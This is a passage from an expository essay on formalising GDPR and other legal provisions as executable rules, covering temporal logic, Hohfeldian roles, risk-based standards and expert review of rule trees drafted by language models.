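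He therefore adds an operator for compensation to the logic, and then shows that a further problem remains. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

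A company without a court order collects personal and medical information together, then destroys the personal information unread. It then has a defence for collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect that information, so it had no right to collect the medical information either. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all said without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal.

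In temporal logic the company comes out as compliant. Let A be the collection of personal information and D the collection of medical information. Deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of a ban, so permission for A is ¬G¬A. That is equivalent to F A, which means only that A happens at some point. Section 3 becomes two formulas:

```
G¬A → G¬D     (a ban on A brings a ban on D)
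F A → F D     (permission for A brings permission for D)
```

The company collected personal information, so G¬A is false and the first formula imposes nothing. The illegal collection makes F A true, and with it "the company may collect personal information". F D is also true because the company collected medical information, so the second formula holds. Destroying the personal information satisfies the formula for the first two sections, and the checker finds no violation.

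Governatori says that this rules out one formalisation, not temporal logic in general. Formulas could still be derived from a list of every lawful sequence of events, but compiling that list would require doing all the legal reasoning first. He also accepts that F is a poor way to express permission, but replies that using it follows naturally from the usual definition, and that a logic without permissions could not represent most real legislation.

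The defeasible logic of Governatori and colleagues avoids the paradox by keeping duties separate from events. An obligation to do something is consistent with the fact that nobody did it, and the two together are a violation. An explicit permission comes from a rule, such as the one about court orders, so nobody can create one by acting illegally. Version C of the Article 33 rule avoids the paradox more simply, by using times only to locate events and deriving the breach as a separate conclusion.

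### Disclosure duties with many items

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR list what a controller must tell people about the use of their data. When PulsePath collects data from a customer, it must tell her, among other things, who it is and how to contact it, why and on what legal basis it will use the data, how long it will keep it, what rights she has, and that she can complain to a supervisory authority. Leaving out any one of the required items is a breach.

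These five items can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and only one of them complies. If the drafter writes ANY instead of ALL, 31 do. The slip is easy to make because the correct operator depends on whether the rule concludes that the company complied or that it breached the duty:

complied = i₁ ∧ i₂ ∧ i₃ ∧ i₄ ∧ i₅

breached = ¬i₁ ∨ ¬i₂ ∨ ¬i₃ ∨ ¬i₄ ∨ ¬i₅

If a drafter negates each item in the first formula but leaves the operator as ALL, then under the resulting rule PulsePath is in breach only if it tells customers nothing.

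Exceptions need the same care. Under Article 13(4), a company need not give a person information she already has. If the drafter makes this an exception to "complied", a customer who already knows everything puts the company in breach. The exception belongs in the rule for breach, and it needs to apply item by item, because a customer may know PulsePath's purposes but not how long it keeps her data:

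```
information_breach
   ANY of:   purposes_missing
             storage_period_missing
             (and so on for each item)

purposes_missing
   ALL of:   data_collected
   UNLESS:   purposes_given
             purposes_already_known
```

Some items are conditional. PulsePath has to name the recipients of the data only if there are any, so the rule needs a condition `shares_data` as well as an exception `recipients_named`. If neither is in the facts, the program finds no breach, even though the facts would be the same for a company that shares data secretly.

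Article 14 covers data that a company obtains from someone else, such as a data broker, and it adds a deadline that depends on later events. The company must inform the person within a reasonable period of at most one month, and no later than when it first uses the data to contact her or passes the data to another recipient. The outer limit is therefore whichever of these times comes first, and the program has to check every item against it, as version C does for a single notice.

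The Council's May draft would relax Article 13 for some low-risk processing in a direct and clearly defined relationship. If the controller had reasonable grounds to assume that a customer already knew its identity, contact details, purposes and legal basis, it would not have to give her the other items on Article 13's list. An encoding would then need an exception that covers the whole list, as well as the separate exceptions for each item. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council's October position also includes changes for "low risk" situations.

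### Evidence that nothing was done

A rule language with times, duties and compensation can represent a late notice, an open deadline and a duty to explain the delay, but no rule language can establish that PulsePath didn't send a notice. Establishing that depends on whether the records would contain any notice that was sent.

A lawyer's summary of the case might omit a notice because the dispute was about something else. PulsePath's incident log is better evidence, because Article 33(5) requires controllers to document leaks so that the authority can check compliance, and the authority's register of notices is better still. If every notice had to arrive through one channel, a missing entry in the register would nearly prove that PulsePath gave no notice, and the drafter would have the kind of complete list that Kowalski wanted.

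The Council's May draft moves towards such a channel by having controllers notify through a national entry point. But it also requires authorities to accept notices by other means when a technical fault blocks that route, so a program would have to check those too. Privacy notices are easier to check because a reviewer can read the whole document to see whether it states the storage period, although the company may have given that information elsewhere.

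The start of the 72 hours is harder to establish, because PulsePath holds most of the evidence of when it became aware of the leak. If nobody has recorded that time, version C has no value for t and finds no breach. A rule for missing times would not establish when the company knew. A program can still avoid false certainty by giving a qualified answer, as the British Nationality Act program did for good character: PulsePath is in breach if it knew of the leak by Monday at 9:00 and no notice reached the authority by Thursday at 9:00.

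## Obligations that depend on who acts and for what purpose

Suppose PulsePath keeps its customers' records with an outside hosting company, and the host notices the intruder first. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the host must tell PulsePath without undue delay, and PulsePath has its own duty to notify the data protection authority. The host emails PulsePath on Monday, but PulsePath tells nobody. Version C of the Article 33 rule checks for a notice before Thursday morning. If someone has entered the host's email as `notified`, the program treats PulsePath as compliant, because the label doesn't include who notified whom.

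### Claims, duties and powers

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in the 1910s that legal relations hold between two parties, and that one party's duty is the other's claim. If PulsePath has a duty to send Sofia her data, Sofia has a claim against PulsePath. Hohfeld also identified powers, which are abilities to change someone's legal position. Sofia exercises a power when she asks for her data, because her request gives PulsePath a duty to respond.

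FLINT, a Dutch notation for legal norms, records each act in a frame with slots for the actor, the recipient, the preconditions and the effects. Its executable relative, eFLINT, appears in van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues (2025), in *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*. Every duty in eFLINT has a holder and a claimant. A drafter who does the same for the leak can write the two duties separately:

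```
must_notify(host, pulsepath, leak)
must_notify(pulsepath, authority, leak)
```

The host's email fulfils its own duty and leaves PulsePath's in force.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR assigns most of its duties by role. Joint controllers decide together why and how to process personal data, and must agree on who performs which duties. A processor, such as PulsePath's host, handles data on a controller's behalf.

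A company can have different roles for different purposes. Under Article 28(10), a processor that itself decides the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. If the host starts analysing the heart-rate records to develop its own product, it becomes a controller for the analysis and needs its own legal ground, but it remains a processor for the storage. A program that stores `host_is_processor` as a fixed fact will miss this change. A safer rule derives the host's role from who decides on each purpose.

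Compact encodings often leave out roles. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) forbids processing by default and lifts the ban with rules such as `Contract ⇒ [P]Proc`, which makes processing permissible if there is a contract. The rule doesn't identify whose contract it is or who does the processing. That is workable inside one hospital process, where everyone knows both, but unsafe when a second organisation wants the same data.

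### The SteelForm case

That happened in the SteelForm case, one of the machine-written encodings that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed. After several accidents, the manufacturer requires its machine operators to have regular health checks with an outside provider. The provider screens them for fatigue, examines their muscles and joints, and gives them mental health questionnaires, all under medical confidentiality. It then reports whether each worker is fit, fit with restrictions or unfit.

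SteelForm connects the provider's platform to its own HR system and also asks for the underlying details, including anxiety scores and medication use. It argues that both organisations are responsible for workplace safety and therefore share one compliance framework.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. The exception in Article 9(2)(h) covers occupational medicine, but only if a professional with a duty of secrecy does the processing or takes responsibility for it. The provider qualifies, but an HR department that wants the scores for planning does not. SteelForm had no explicit consent and no other exception to rely on. Joint responsibility would not help either, because the GDPR's article on joint controllers divides duties and doesn't create an exception to Article 9.

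The generated rules assessed the health programme as a whole. A small rule with the same flaw looks like this:

```
health_data_use_allowed
   ANY of:   explicit_consent
             occupational_medicine
```

The provider's examinations are occupational medicine, so `occupational_medicine` is in the list of facts and the evaluator returns "true". The user asked about HR, but HR is in neither the rule nor the facts, so the answer would be the same for an insurance company.

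In a language with variables, the drafter can name the actor, the data and the purpose:

```
article_9_allows(Actor, Data, Purpose)
   ANY of:   explicit_consent(Actor, Data, Purpose)
             medical_exception(Actor, Purpose)

medical_exception(Actor, Purpose)
   ALL of:   occupational_medicine(Purpose)
             duty_of_secrecy(Actor)
```

The facts are now `occupational_medicine(fitness_assessment)` and `duty_of_secrecy(provider)`. The user asks about `article_9_allows(hr, anxiety_scores, staff_planning)`.

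1. The evaluator looks for HR's explicit consent to use the scores for staff planning. It finds none, so this condition is false.
2. It moves down to `medical_exception(hr, staff_planning)`, where both conditions must hold. No fact classes staff planning as occupational medicine, so the exception fails.
3. Neither alternative holds, and the evaluator returns "false".

The same rules still allow the provider to assess fitness. The table gives their answers for each combination of actor and purpose.

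| Who uses the anxiety scores | To assess fitness for work | To plan staffing |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | allowed | not allowed |
| SteelForm's HR department | not allowed | not allowed |

The rule without arguments returns "allowed" in all four cases, so it wrongly allows three of them. Both arguments are necessary. A rule that named only the purpose would let HR obtain the scores by saying it wanted to assess fitness, and a rule that named only the actor would let the provider reuse the scores for anything.

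The type of data matters as well. SteelForm may need to know that a worker is "fit with restrictions" to give her suitable work, and Article 9(2)(b), which covers duties under employment law, could allow that. A drafter can add this exception for the fitness result without extending it to the anxiety scores.

### How experts have encoded roles

Experts were writing roles into GDPR rules before language models began drafting such rules. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) presents a collection of GDPR rules as the largest public one in its format. It contains 966 formulae: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules, which define what counts as what, for example when processing counts as lawful.

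There are so many constitutive rules partly because each obligation or permission has a companion rule that records who holds it. At one companion each, these make up 347 of the 619 constitutive rules. Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues explain in *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic* that these records allow one duty to depend on another. Under Article 17(2), for instance, a controller that has published someone's data and now has to erase it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers processing it. The DAPRECO formula has separate variables for the controller that must erase the data and the one that holds a copy. The person who asked for erasure arguably holds the claim to have this duty performed, but the message goes to another controller, so a full account would need separate variables for claimant and recipient.

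DAPRECO takes much of its vocabulary from PrOnto, an ontology (a structured vocabulary) that covers data, actors, purposes and legal bases. PrOnto gives each act of processing a yes-or-no attribute for lawfulness but doesn't specify when the answer is yes. DAPRECO adds those conditions. Its rule for consent says, in outline, that an act of processing is lawful if:

- a controller has nominated a processor, which carries out the processing;
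- the processing has a purpose;
- the person whose data it is has given consent, and that consent authorises the purpose.

"Lawful" is still a yes-or-no label here, but it applies to a single event with its own actor, data and purpose. The provider's examination and HR's staff planning would be two events, and the lawfulness of one would not carry over to the other.

Naming roles can also introduce errors. Read literally, the consent rule requires a processor in every case. A small shop that handles its own customer data has none, so its processing would not count as lawful under the rule unless someone recorded the shop as its own processor.

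The eFLINT encoding handles this better. Van Binsbergen and colleagues define a lawful request by its actor, action, purpose and dataset. In the basic case, the action must be necessary for the purpose, and a controller must have a legal basis for that use of the dataset. The actor must be either that controller or a processor whose agreement with the controller names the purpose. The last condition gives the right result for PulsePath's host, whose agreement covers storage. If the host requests to analyse heart rates for its own product, the request fails unless the host is listed as a controller with its own legal basis.

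The example of the Dutch telecoms company KPN has the same structure as SteelForm's case. When KPN passes a tapped phone call to a law enforcement agency, it relies on its legal obligation to do so, and the agency relies on its public authority. Each is an independent controller and has to justify its own part. The example describes KPN's real legal position, though KPN doesn't use the software. The encoding does not yet cover joint controllers, so it could not assess SteelForm's claim to be a joint controller.

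### Data that is personal for one holder and not another

Roles can also determine whether information counts as personal data. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2025, concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected the comments and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information that linked them to the people who wrote them. The SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte. Some of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them.

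The Court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". It may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people it relates to, but not for a recipient that cannot. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls this a relative approach. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which closely parallels the GDPR.

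An atom such as `personal_data(comments)` therefore cannot be right for both organisations. It needs a second argument, as in `personal_data(comments, srb)`, and the drafter must choose the correct holder for each duty. A lower court had held that the EDPS should have examined whether the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. The Court of Justice rejected this because the duty to inform is part of the relationship between the authors and the SRB. The test is whether the SRB could identify the authors when it collected the comments, so the duty applied even if Deloitte could not identify them.

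### The cost of naming everyone

Each argument adds facts that someone has to supply. SteelForm's original rule needed only one label, while the new version needs facts about particular actors and purposes. Their names also have to match, as the consent labels did for Article 17.

Four arguments may still be too few. In an example from van Binsbergen and colleagues, a company has contracts to deliver goods to Alice and Bob. Both contracts list the purpose as `DeliverGoods`, so the rules would also let the company use Alice's record when delivering Bob's parcel. Linking the purpose to a particular order fixes this but requires more facts.

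This system usually refuses a request when facts are missing. For example, before a company can reuse data for a new purpose, someone must state that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The designers rejected having the program assume compatibility by default, because it would then treat the processing as lawful even if someone forgot to do the assessment.

The condition that everyone in a dataset has consented holds automatically if nobody has listed the people in the dataset, because there is then no one on the list who has not consented. Van Binsbergen and colleagues warn that a malicious user could exploit this, so their system still needs outside audits.

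### Language or translator?

The law causes some of the difficulty, because organisations can dispute who decided on a purpose, and courts can disagree about whose point of view matters. But a translator can find most of the necessary distinctions in the text of the GDPR. It usually states whether a duty falls on the controller or the processor, and Article 9 describes who may rely on the medical exception.

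Pythen makes them hard to keep because, as Nguyen and Satoh define it, an actor can appear only as part of a label. With two actors, four kinds of data and two purposes, a drafter would need 16 labels such as `hr_uses_anxiety_scores_for_planning`, and the evaluator would have no way to link those that concerned the same actor. She could instead run the tree separately for each actor and purpose, as with Elena's invoice and browsing history. That would have given the right answer for SteelForm, so the error was avoidable in Pythen. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the model's treatment of the whole programme as one unit, not to a misreading of Article 9.

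A richer language does not guarantee a better translation. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to translate four short norms into the logic behind DAPRECO. One required a manager's secretary to write in his agenda anything he had a duty to do. The model's rule had an argument for the manager but never used it, and checked only whether the task was on a general list. One of the model's own test cases concerned Dave, who was not a manager. The model correctly predicted in a comment that Dave's secretary would have no duty, but its code gave her one. Wiles noticed the error only while preparing the paper.

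This was a single session with a model from January 2024, so it doesn't indicate how often current models make such mistakes. It shows that a rule can name an actor even though its result doesn't depend on who the actor is. A tester can check for this by changing only the actor, for example from the provider to HR, and seeing whether the answer changes where it legally should.

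## Standards that vary with risk

PulsePath and its hosting company both have to keep the heart-rate records secure. Article 32 of the GDPR places this duty on both controllers and processors, so a program can find that the duty applies without determining whether the host is a controller or a processor. The program also has to determine how much security is enough, but the article gives no figure.

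Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "drive no faster than 50 km/h", sets out in advance what counts as too fast, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court to decide afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for courts. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question from timing, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

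Even rules have unclear edges, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A ban on vehicles in a park covers a lorry, but perhaps not roller skates. The computer scientists Bench-Capon and Visser recount in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems* that Hart thought every rule has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which nobody can decide by deduction. He didn't see this purely as a defect, because lawmakers cannot foresee every case and need to leave room for later decisions.

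### Comparing two quantities

Article 32(1), as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing*, requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The organisation must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and context of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article lists example measures, including encryption and the ability to restore data after an incident, but introduces them with "inter alia as appropriate", so encryption is not always required and is not always enough.

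Under the accompanying recital, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 32*, a law firm's page on the provision, an organisation evaluates the risks and adopts measures to reduce them, considering the state of the art and the cost in relation to those risks and the nature of the data. The legal test is a comparison:

appropriate = (protection given ≥ protection required)

The left side depends on what the organisation has done. The right side varies by case, rising with the risk and as better methods become available, though the cost of those methods can keep it lower.

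Suppose a gardening club keeps 400 email addresses for its newsletter, and a hospital keeps the records of 200,000 patients. Both encrypt their data and require a password. A drafter encodes Article 32 as a checklist:

```
security_appropriate
   ALL of:   encryption
             access_control
```

The evaluator returns "true" for both. For the club this is probably right, since a thief would get only a list of gardeners' addresses. But at the hospital, the staff on each ward share one login, anyone logged in can open any patient's file, and the only backups are on the same network as the originals. An employee could read a neighbour's psychiatric history, and an attacker who locked the network would leave doctors without records.

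The table puts both quantities on a scale from 1 to 5. The numbers are invented, and the GDPR has no such scale.

| Case | Protection given | Protection required | Appropriate? | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The club's newsletter | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| The hospital, with the same two measures | 2 | 4 | no | yes |
| The hospital, after adding personal logins, checks on who opens files, and offline backups | 4 | 4 | yes | yes |
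| The club, after marking which members have joined its group for people with depression | 2 | 3 | no | yes |

In the last row the club has not changed its security at all. It breaches Article 32 because the requirement has risen.

A stricter checklist that demanded everything in the third row would give the right answers for the hospital, but would reject the ordinary newsletter. No checklist of these measures can be right for both, because the first two rows agree on every atom and the law treats them differently. The drafter has to add something about the risk:

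```
security_appropriate
   ANY of:   strong_measures
             basic_measures_enough

basic_measures_enough
   ALL of:   encryption
             access_control
   UNLESS:   high_risk
```

If nobody enters `high_risk`, the rule holds the hospital to the same standard as the newsletter. Turning the exception into a condition, `low_risk`, would reverse the default, as with the threshold in Article 33. This would be safer and would suit a provision that expects organisations to evaluate their risks.

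Two levels of risk are still crude, and a single number for protection doesn't distinguish between kinds of protection. Strong encryption does not help a doctor who cannot open the records, so a more exact encoding would require confidentiality and availability each to be sufficient.

The atoms for the measures also omit differences. Someone could enter `encryption` for a hospital that encrypts its laptops but not its backups, or that stores the key next to the data. An encryption method that was sound when the hospital installed it may also be easy to break five years later. The encoding then becomes too permissive, although nobody has changed the rule or the measures. Nguyen and colleagues found that generated rules for Article 32 worked well when the scenario specified continuing security duties instead of safeguards in place at one moment. However, they list risk-calibrated duties in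 general among the structures for which the generated rules tended to be too permissive.

### A judgement entered as a fact

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR also requires a comparison. It allows a company to process personal data when necessary for its own or a third party's legitimate interest, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the person concerned override that interest. Absolute rights do not allow this kind of balancing.

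One of the generated cases that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed concerns MediShip, a German online pharmacy. Anna orders an asthma inhaler on prescription. The checkout page has a separate, unticked box for marketing emails, and she leaves it unticked. The drafting agent's facts for the marketing emails included these four (with shorter names here):

```
needed_for_interests
needed_for_contract
needed_for_legal_duty
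rights_do_not_override
```

The last atom is the result of the balancing test. The agent supplied it as an input, so the evaluator did no balancing. The verifying agents reviewed the facts and accepted them.

Nguyen and colleagues think the atom is wrong, because the unticked box shows that Anna neither expected nor agreed to promotional emails. MediShip's lawyer might reply that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest under recital 47 of the GDPR, and that declining to consent is not the same as objecting. Whoever is right, the atom doesn't record who made the judgement or why.

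The second and third atoms contain a simpler mistake. MediShip needs Anna's address to deliver the inhaler and must keep certain records by law, but the scenario makes clear that neither the contract nor a legal duty requires it to send her advertisements. The atoms' labels don't name a purpose, so facts about the order were applied to the marketing, much as the medical provider's exception was applied to SteelForm's HR department. Article 6(1) requires only one ground, so in a rule tree that follows the article, `needed_for_contract` would make the emails lawful by itself, even if the balancing atom were corrected.

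### Leaving the question open, or fixing it in advance

Treating the balance as an atom is a reasonable method if the right person supplies its value. It suited the British Nationality Act because, as Sergot and colleagues noted, the Act's vague phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail. Bench-Capon, in *Open Texture and Argumentation*, illustrates the drawback with an imaginary benefit for pensioners whose home is "hard to heat". The user tells the program that Peter is a pensioner, that he lives at 23 Acacia Avenue and that the house is hard to heat, and the program awards the benefit. This is logically correct, but the user had to decide whether the house is hard to heat, which was the difficult question. Answering it with authority requires knowing what adjudicators have decided about other houses.

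The method preserves the statute's structure and leaves the decision with a person. However, two users can answer differently about the same house, and the program treats this question just like one about age. For MediShip, a language model answered instead of the user, but it lacked the authority that makes the method acceptable.

A drafter could instead set a threshold, such as a heating bill above a certain amount. This makes the answers predictable, but Bench-Capon and Sergot rejected it in an early paper because it imposes an interpretation that the courts may not share. Their objection doesn't apply when the legislature has set the threshold itself, as with a blood-alcohol limit for drivers, but a ban on "dangerous driving" contains no such number.

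Presumptions are less rigid. Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, imagines a benefit for claimants whom a judge considers deserving. If judges had always found widows deserving, a program could presume that the next widow is too. It would have to label this presumption as a generalisation from past cases, because no judge is bound to follow it.

A drafter can also state conditions that clearly satisfy or clearly fail a standard and leave the cases in between undecided. Under Article 32, the club's ordinary newsletter would clearly pass, and publishing patient records on an open website would clearly fail. This division corresponds closely to Hart's core and penumbra. The rules then need a third answer, "not settled". The closed-world assumption removes that answer by treating every failure to prove adequacy as a finding of inadequacy.

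### Weighing factors

With weights, a program could decide the unsettled cases too. If the drafter gives MediShip's commercial interest 5 points, Anna's unticked box 3 and the sensitivity of a pharmacy's customer list 3, Anna wins by 6 to 5. If the drafter gives the commercial interest 7 points instead, MediShip wins, and nothing in the GDPR shows which number is right. This is why Bench-Capon and Sergot dismissed numerical methods, including fuzzy logic, as having a spurious "appearance of precision".

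Comparing a case with past cases can avoid the need to assign weights. HYPO, a program for American trade-secret law, places each case on several dimensions, such as how many people knew the secret. Each dimension has a direction, so the claim gets weaker as the number of people who knew increases. A later program, CATO, uses yes/no factors instead, which are easier to encode but lose differences of degree.

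Dimensions suit Article 32 well. Suppose a regulator has held that a clinic with 5,000 patients breached the article by using shared logins and backups like the hospital's. The hospital holds equally sensitive data on far more people, so the decision applies even more strongly to it. In general, a new case is a breach if, on every dimension, its risk is at least as high and its protection no better than in a past case that was a breach.

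This inference does not require weighing, for example, patient numbers against password strength. It does not apply to a dental practice with fewer patients than the clinic but weaker passwords, because the first difference favors the practice and the second counts against it. In such cases, HYPO and CATO present arguments for both sides and leave the choice to the user.

Later researchers tried to represent the choice as well. In the American case *Pierson v. Post*, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it. The majority held that Post had no claim without physically seizing the animal, because any looser test would make the law unclear. The minority wanted to encourage fox hunting, which they considered useful. Bench-Capon attributes the disagreement to how the two groups ranked clarity and social usefulness. A program can record the majority's ranking, cite the case as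 its source and apply it to the next dispute. This preserves the reason for the choice, but another court may rank the values differently.

### Returning several answers

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) took another approach in s(LAW), a system that can return more than one answer and give reasons for each. They tested it on the rules for allocating secondary-school places in Madrid. A pupil needs one common qualification, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific to the school, such as living nearby. "Nearby" means in the same district, except in a case of *force majeure*, an abnormal and unforeseeable event that nobody could have avoided. The regulations don't list such events, so the encoding contains a pair of rules that amount to this:

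```
force_majeure      if  not no_force_majeure
no_force_majeure   if  not force_majeure
```

The system uses answer set programming, which searches for every consistent set of conclusions, so it can handle the pair even though it looks circular. The pair has two such sets, one with *force majeure* and one without.

Arias and colleagues entered six invented pupils into the system. The third belongs to a large family but lives outside the district and has no other link to the school. The system finds that she may have a place, assuming *force majeure*. When the user excludes that assumption, it finds no way to admit her. When documents are missing, it likewise shows what follows if they exist and if they don't.

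Schools may also add their own criterion, and the encoding uses the same device to produce one outcome where the school applies it and one where it does not. The fifth pupil can get a place through a criterion for foreign pupils. The sixth cannot get one through a criterion for a particular ethnic group, but only because the drafter entered the fact `race_discrimination(specific_etnia)`, which makes the program reject that criterion as racial discrimination. As with MediShip, the program takes a contested legal judgement as an input, although here a reader can find it in the explanation.

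The encoding represents discretion and undefined legal concepts with the same pair of rules, so both produce two answers, but the law treats them differently. A school with discretion may choose either lawful option, and Arias and colleagues explain that a Spanish judge will not review its choice. *Force majeure* is an undefined legal concept, so a judge can decide that the school applied it wrongly. "Appropriate" security is like *force majeure* in this respect. If a program returned one answer in which the hospital's security was adequate and another in which it wasn't, the hospital would not be free to pick the one it preferred.

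The system preserves alternatives that a single yes or no would hide, but only those someone has thought of in advance, such as *force majeure*, which the drafter put in the program. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* makes a related argument against full automation, which would limit lawyers to the interpretations the programmer had anticipated. Its proposed system therefore asks the user for further knowledge as it runs.

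### The dispute over interpretation

All these methods assume that a drafter can separate the settled parts of a provision from the parts that need judgement. Sergot and colleagues made this assumption only to apply regulations to individual cases, and expressly did not try to simulate legal reasoning as a whole.

Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, rejects the assumption, arguing that law has no agreed core of meaning for a program to contain because lawyers establish what a provision means by arguing against each other. He imagines two opponents in court, each with a printout in their own favor. Leith, a legal scholar who began in computer science, had already published an attack on logic programming in law in 1986.

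His evidence comes partly from interviews with barristers. One said that almost every case depended on the judge. Another, who worked on alcohol licensing, said that courts had defined every word of the statute, and that clients with money at stake would pay senior barristers to argue the smallest point. Barristers also valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules.

Bench-Capon concedes a good deal to this kind of criticism. In reply to Robert Moles, another legal theorist who denied that law consists of rules, he rewrote the encoding of his imaginary benefit so that even age depends on the judge:

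```
award_benefit
   ALL of:   judge_holds(claimant_over_65)
             judge_holds(claimant_lives_in_uk)
             claimant_seems_deserving_to_judge
```

A judge might decide that a 55-year-old with a very hard life counts as 65, though the decision would be difficult to justify. Bench-Capon argues in defence that the rules identify the issues, and that each "yes" is a separate legal decision by someone entitled to make it. He grants that Moles's criticism may be fair of the original Nationality Act program, but not of later systems that make the user's role clear.

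He also has evidence that legislators themselves separate fixed conditions from flexible ones. While he worked at Britain's social security department, it ran a pension for married women who were too ill to do paid work or "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". Officials chose "substantial" so that adjudicators could respond to individual circumstances. The adjudicators' decisions varied widely, and a tribunal then settled on a more generous meaning than the department had intended. The legislature amended the law to restore the original policy. A program with an atom for "substantial" could have stayed the same through the differing decisions and the tribunal's ruling, but only because it left users to decide what counted as substantial.

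Leith's interviews are good evidence about litigation but weaker evidence about law as a whole, because barristers mostly see cases that somebody thought worth fighting. They are unlikely to see clear questions, such as whether a 30-year-old is over 65, or minor matters, such as the gardening club's newsletter. His objection that an encoding is static while courts keep reinterpreting the law is harder to answer. Labelling each presumption with the cases behind it, as Bench-Capon proposes, would at least help a drafter see what to revise after a new judgment.

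### What the law has not decided

Much of the trouble with standards that vary with risk comes from how they are encoded. A language with numbers can compare protection with risk, and a careful translator can keep the purpose of MediShip's emails separate from the purpose of Anna's order. The legal difficulty is that, in an unsettled case, the required level of protection does not yet exist as a figure or list to copy.

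Kaplow's distinction between timing and detail explains why adding more atoms cannot remove this difficulty. A program's content must be set before it runs, but part of a standard's content is decided only after people have acted. A drafter who supplies that part in advance has in effect made a rule. This may be worthwhile, since thousands of clubs send newsletters and deciding once what they need takes less work than deciding thousands of times. But a regulator can disregard the drafter's threshold unless the law gives her the authority to set it.

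The size of the gap also depends on the resources people have to challenge the wording. *The challenge of open-texture in law* proposes measuring open texture to help judge whether a regulation is feasible to encode, and lists both the words and these resources among the forces that affect open texture. The licensing barrister's clients had such resources, and so would a hospital facing a large fine. The word "appropriate" may therefore cause no dispute for the newsletter but years of litigation for the hospital.

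## What expert reviewers found in machine-written GDPR rules

Sofia's portability request, SteelForm's health checks and MediShip's marketing emails all come from one experiment. Nguyen and colleagues had language models write rules for GDPR articles, then had people review the rules. The strength of these cases as evidence depends on how the researchers produced and selected them.

### Five agents and a pass mark

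A drafting agent received one article at a time. It wrote a story of 200 to 300 words ending in a yes-or-no question, a rule tree to answer that question, and a list of the atoms that were true in the story. After the evaluator computed the answer, four verifying agents each gave written feedback and a score from 0 to 100:

- the scenario agent judged whether the story was realistic, relevant to the article and detailed enough to settle the question;
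- the representation agent checked that the rule tree followed Pythen's format;
- the logical agent checked that the answer followed from the rules and facts;
- the legal agent judged whether the rules and facts captured the article.

A sample passed once its average score exceeded 70. Otherwise, the drafting agent used the feedback to try again. Nguyen and colleagues chose 70 as a practical compromise, high enough to indicate a sound structure but low enough to leave minor errors for people to fix.

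Only the legal agent compared the rules with the law, and its score counted for a quarter of the average. A sample that scored 90 from each of the other three agents could pass with 11 from the legal agent. The paper gives no breakdown of the scores, so it is unclear whether any sample passed this way, but a minimum legal score would have prevented it.

400 samples passed. The reviewers selected 120 of these in which the facts and the law seemed clear. Six annotators with experience in AI and legal reasoning sorted the 120 into good and bad cases, with only one annotator judging each sample. A legal expert then reviewed the sorted cases.

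The generated rules usually matched expert judgement when the law attached a result to explicit triggers and the story included the decisive facts, as in Sofia's case. They did badly with absolute rights, duties to disclose several items, breaches by omission and duties that vary with risk. Nguyen and colleagues found that encodings of these structures tended to be too permissive because they balanced interests where the law forbids balancing, had no atom for a legally important absence, or merged separate actors or purposes, as with SteelForm.

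They blame most of the errors on choices about what the atoms should distinguish rather than on faulty logic. Nguyen and Satoh had suggested that Pythen's simple structure would make a model's output easier to validate and debug. It does make a missing field or an invalid operator easier to catch, but a rule can follow the format and still misstate the law.

### A safeguard that removes the right

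In Nina's case against StrideSync, the identity check that the model added as a condition of her portability right was one level down in the tree. With shorter names, the lower rule is:

```
data_about_requester
   ALL of:   identity_verified
             personal_data_of_requester
   UNLESS:   third_party_data
```

Suppose StrideSync has not yet verified the requester's identity. The evaluator finds no `identity_verified` fact, so it treats the condition that the data is about the requester as false. The top-level portability rule needs that condition, so it fails too. The intermediate result is wrong, because Nina's running logs are about Nina whether or not StrideSync has verified her identity. But a reviewer who read only the top-level rule would see nothing unusual, since portability does require the data to be about the requester.

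Lawyers distinguish a substantive right from the procedural safeguards for exercising it. Under Article 12(6) of the GDPR, a controller with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity may ask for more information, which can delay the transfer but doesn't extinguish the right. If the right exists and only Nina's identity is in doubt, StrideSync has to ask her for proof and then deal with the request. If the program returns "no right" instead, StrideSync may close the request.

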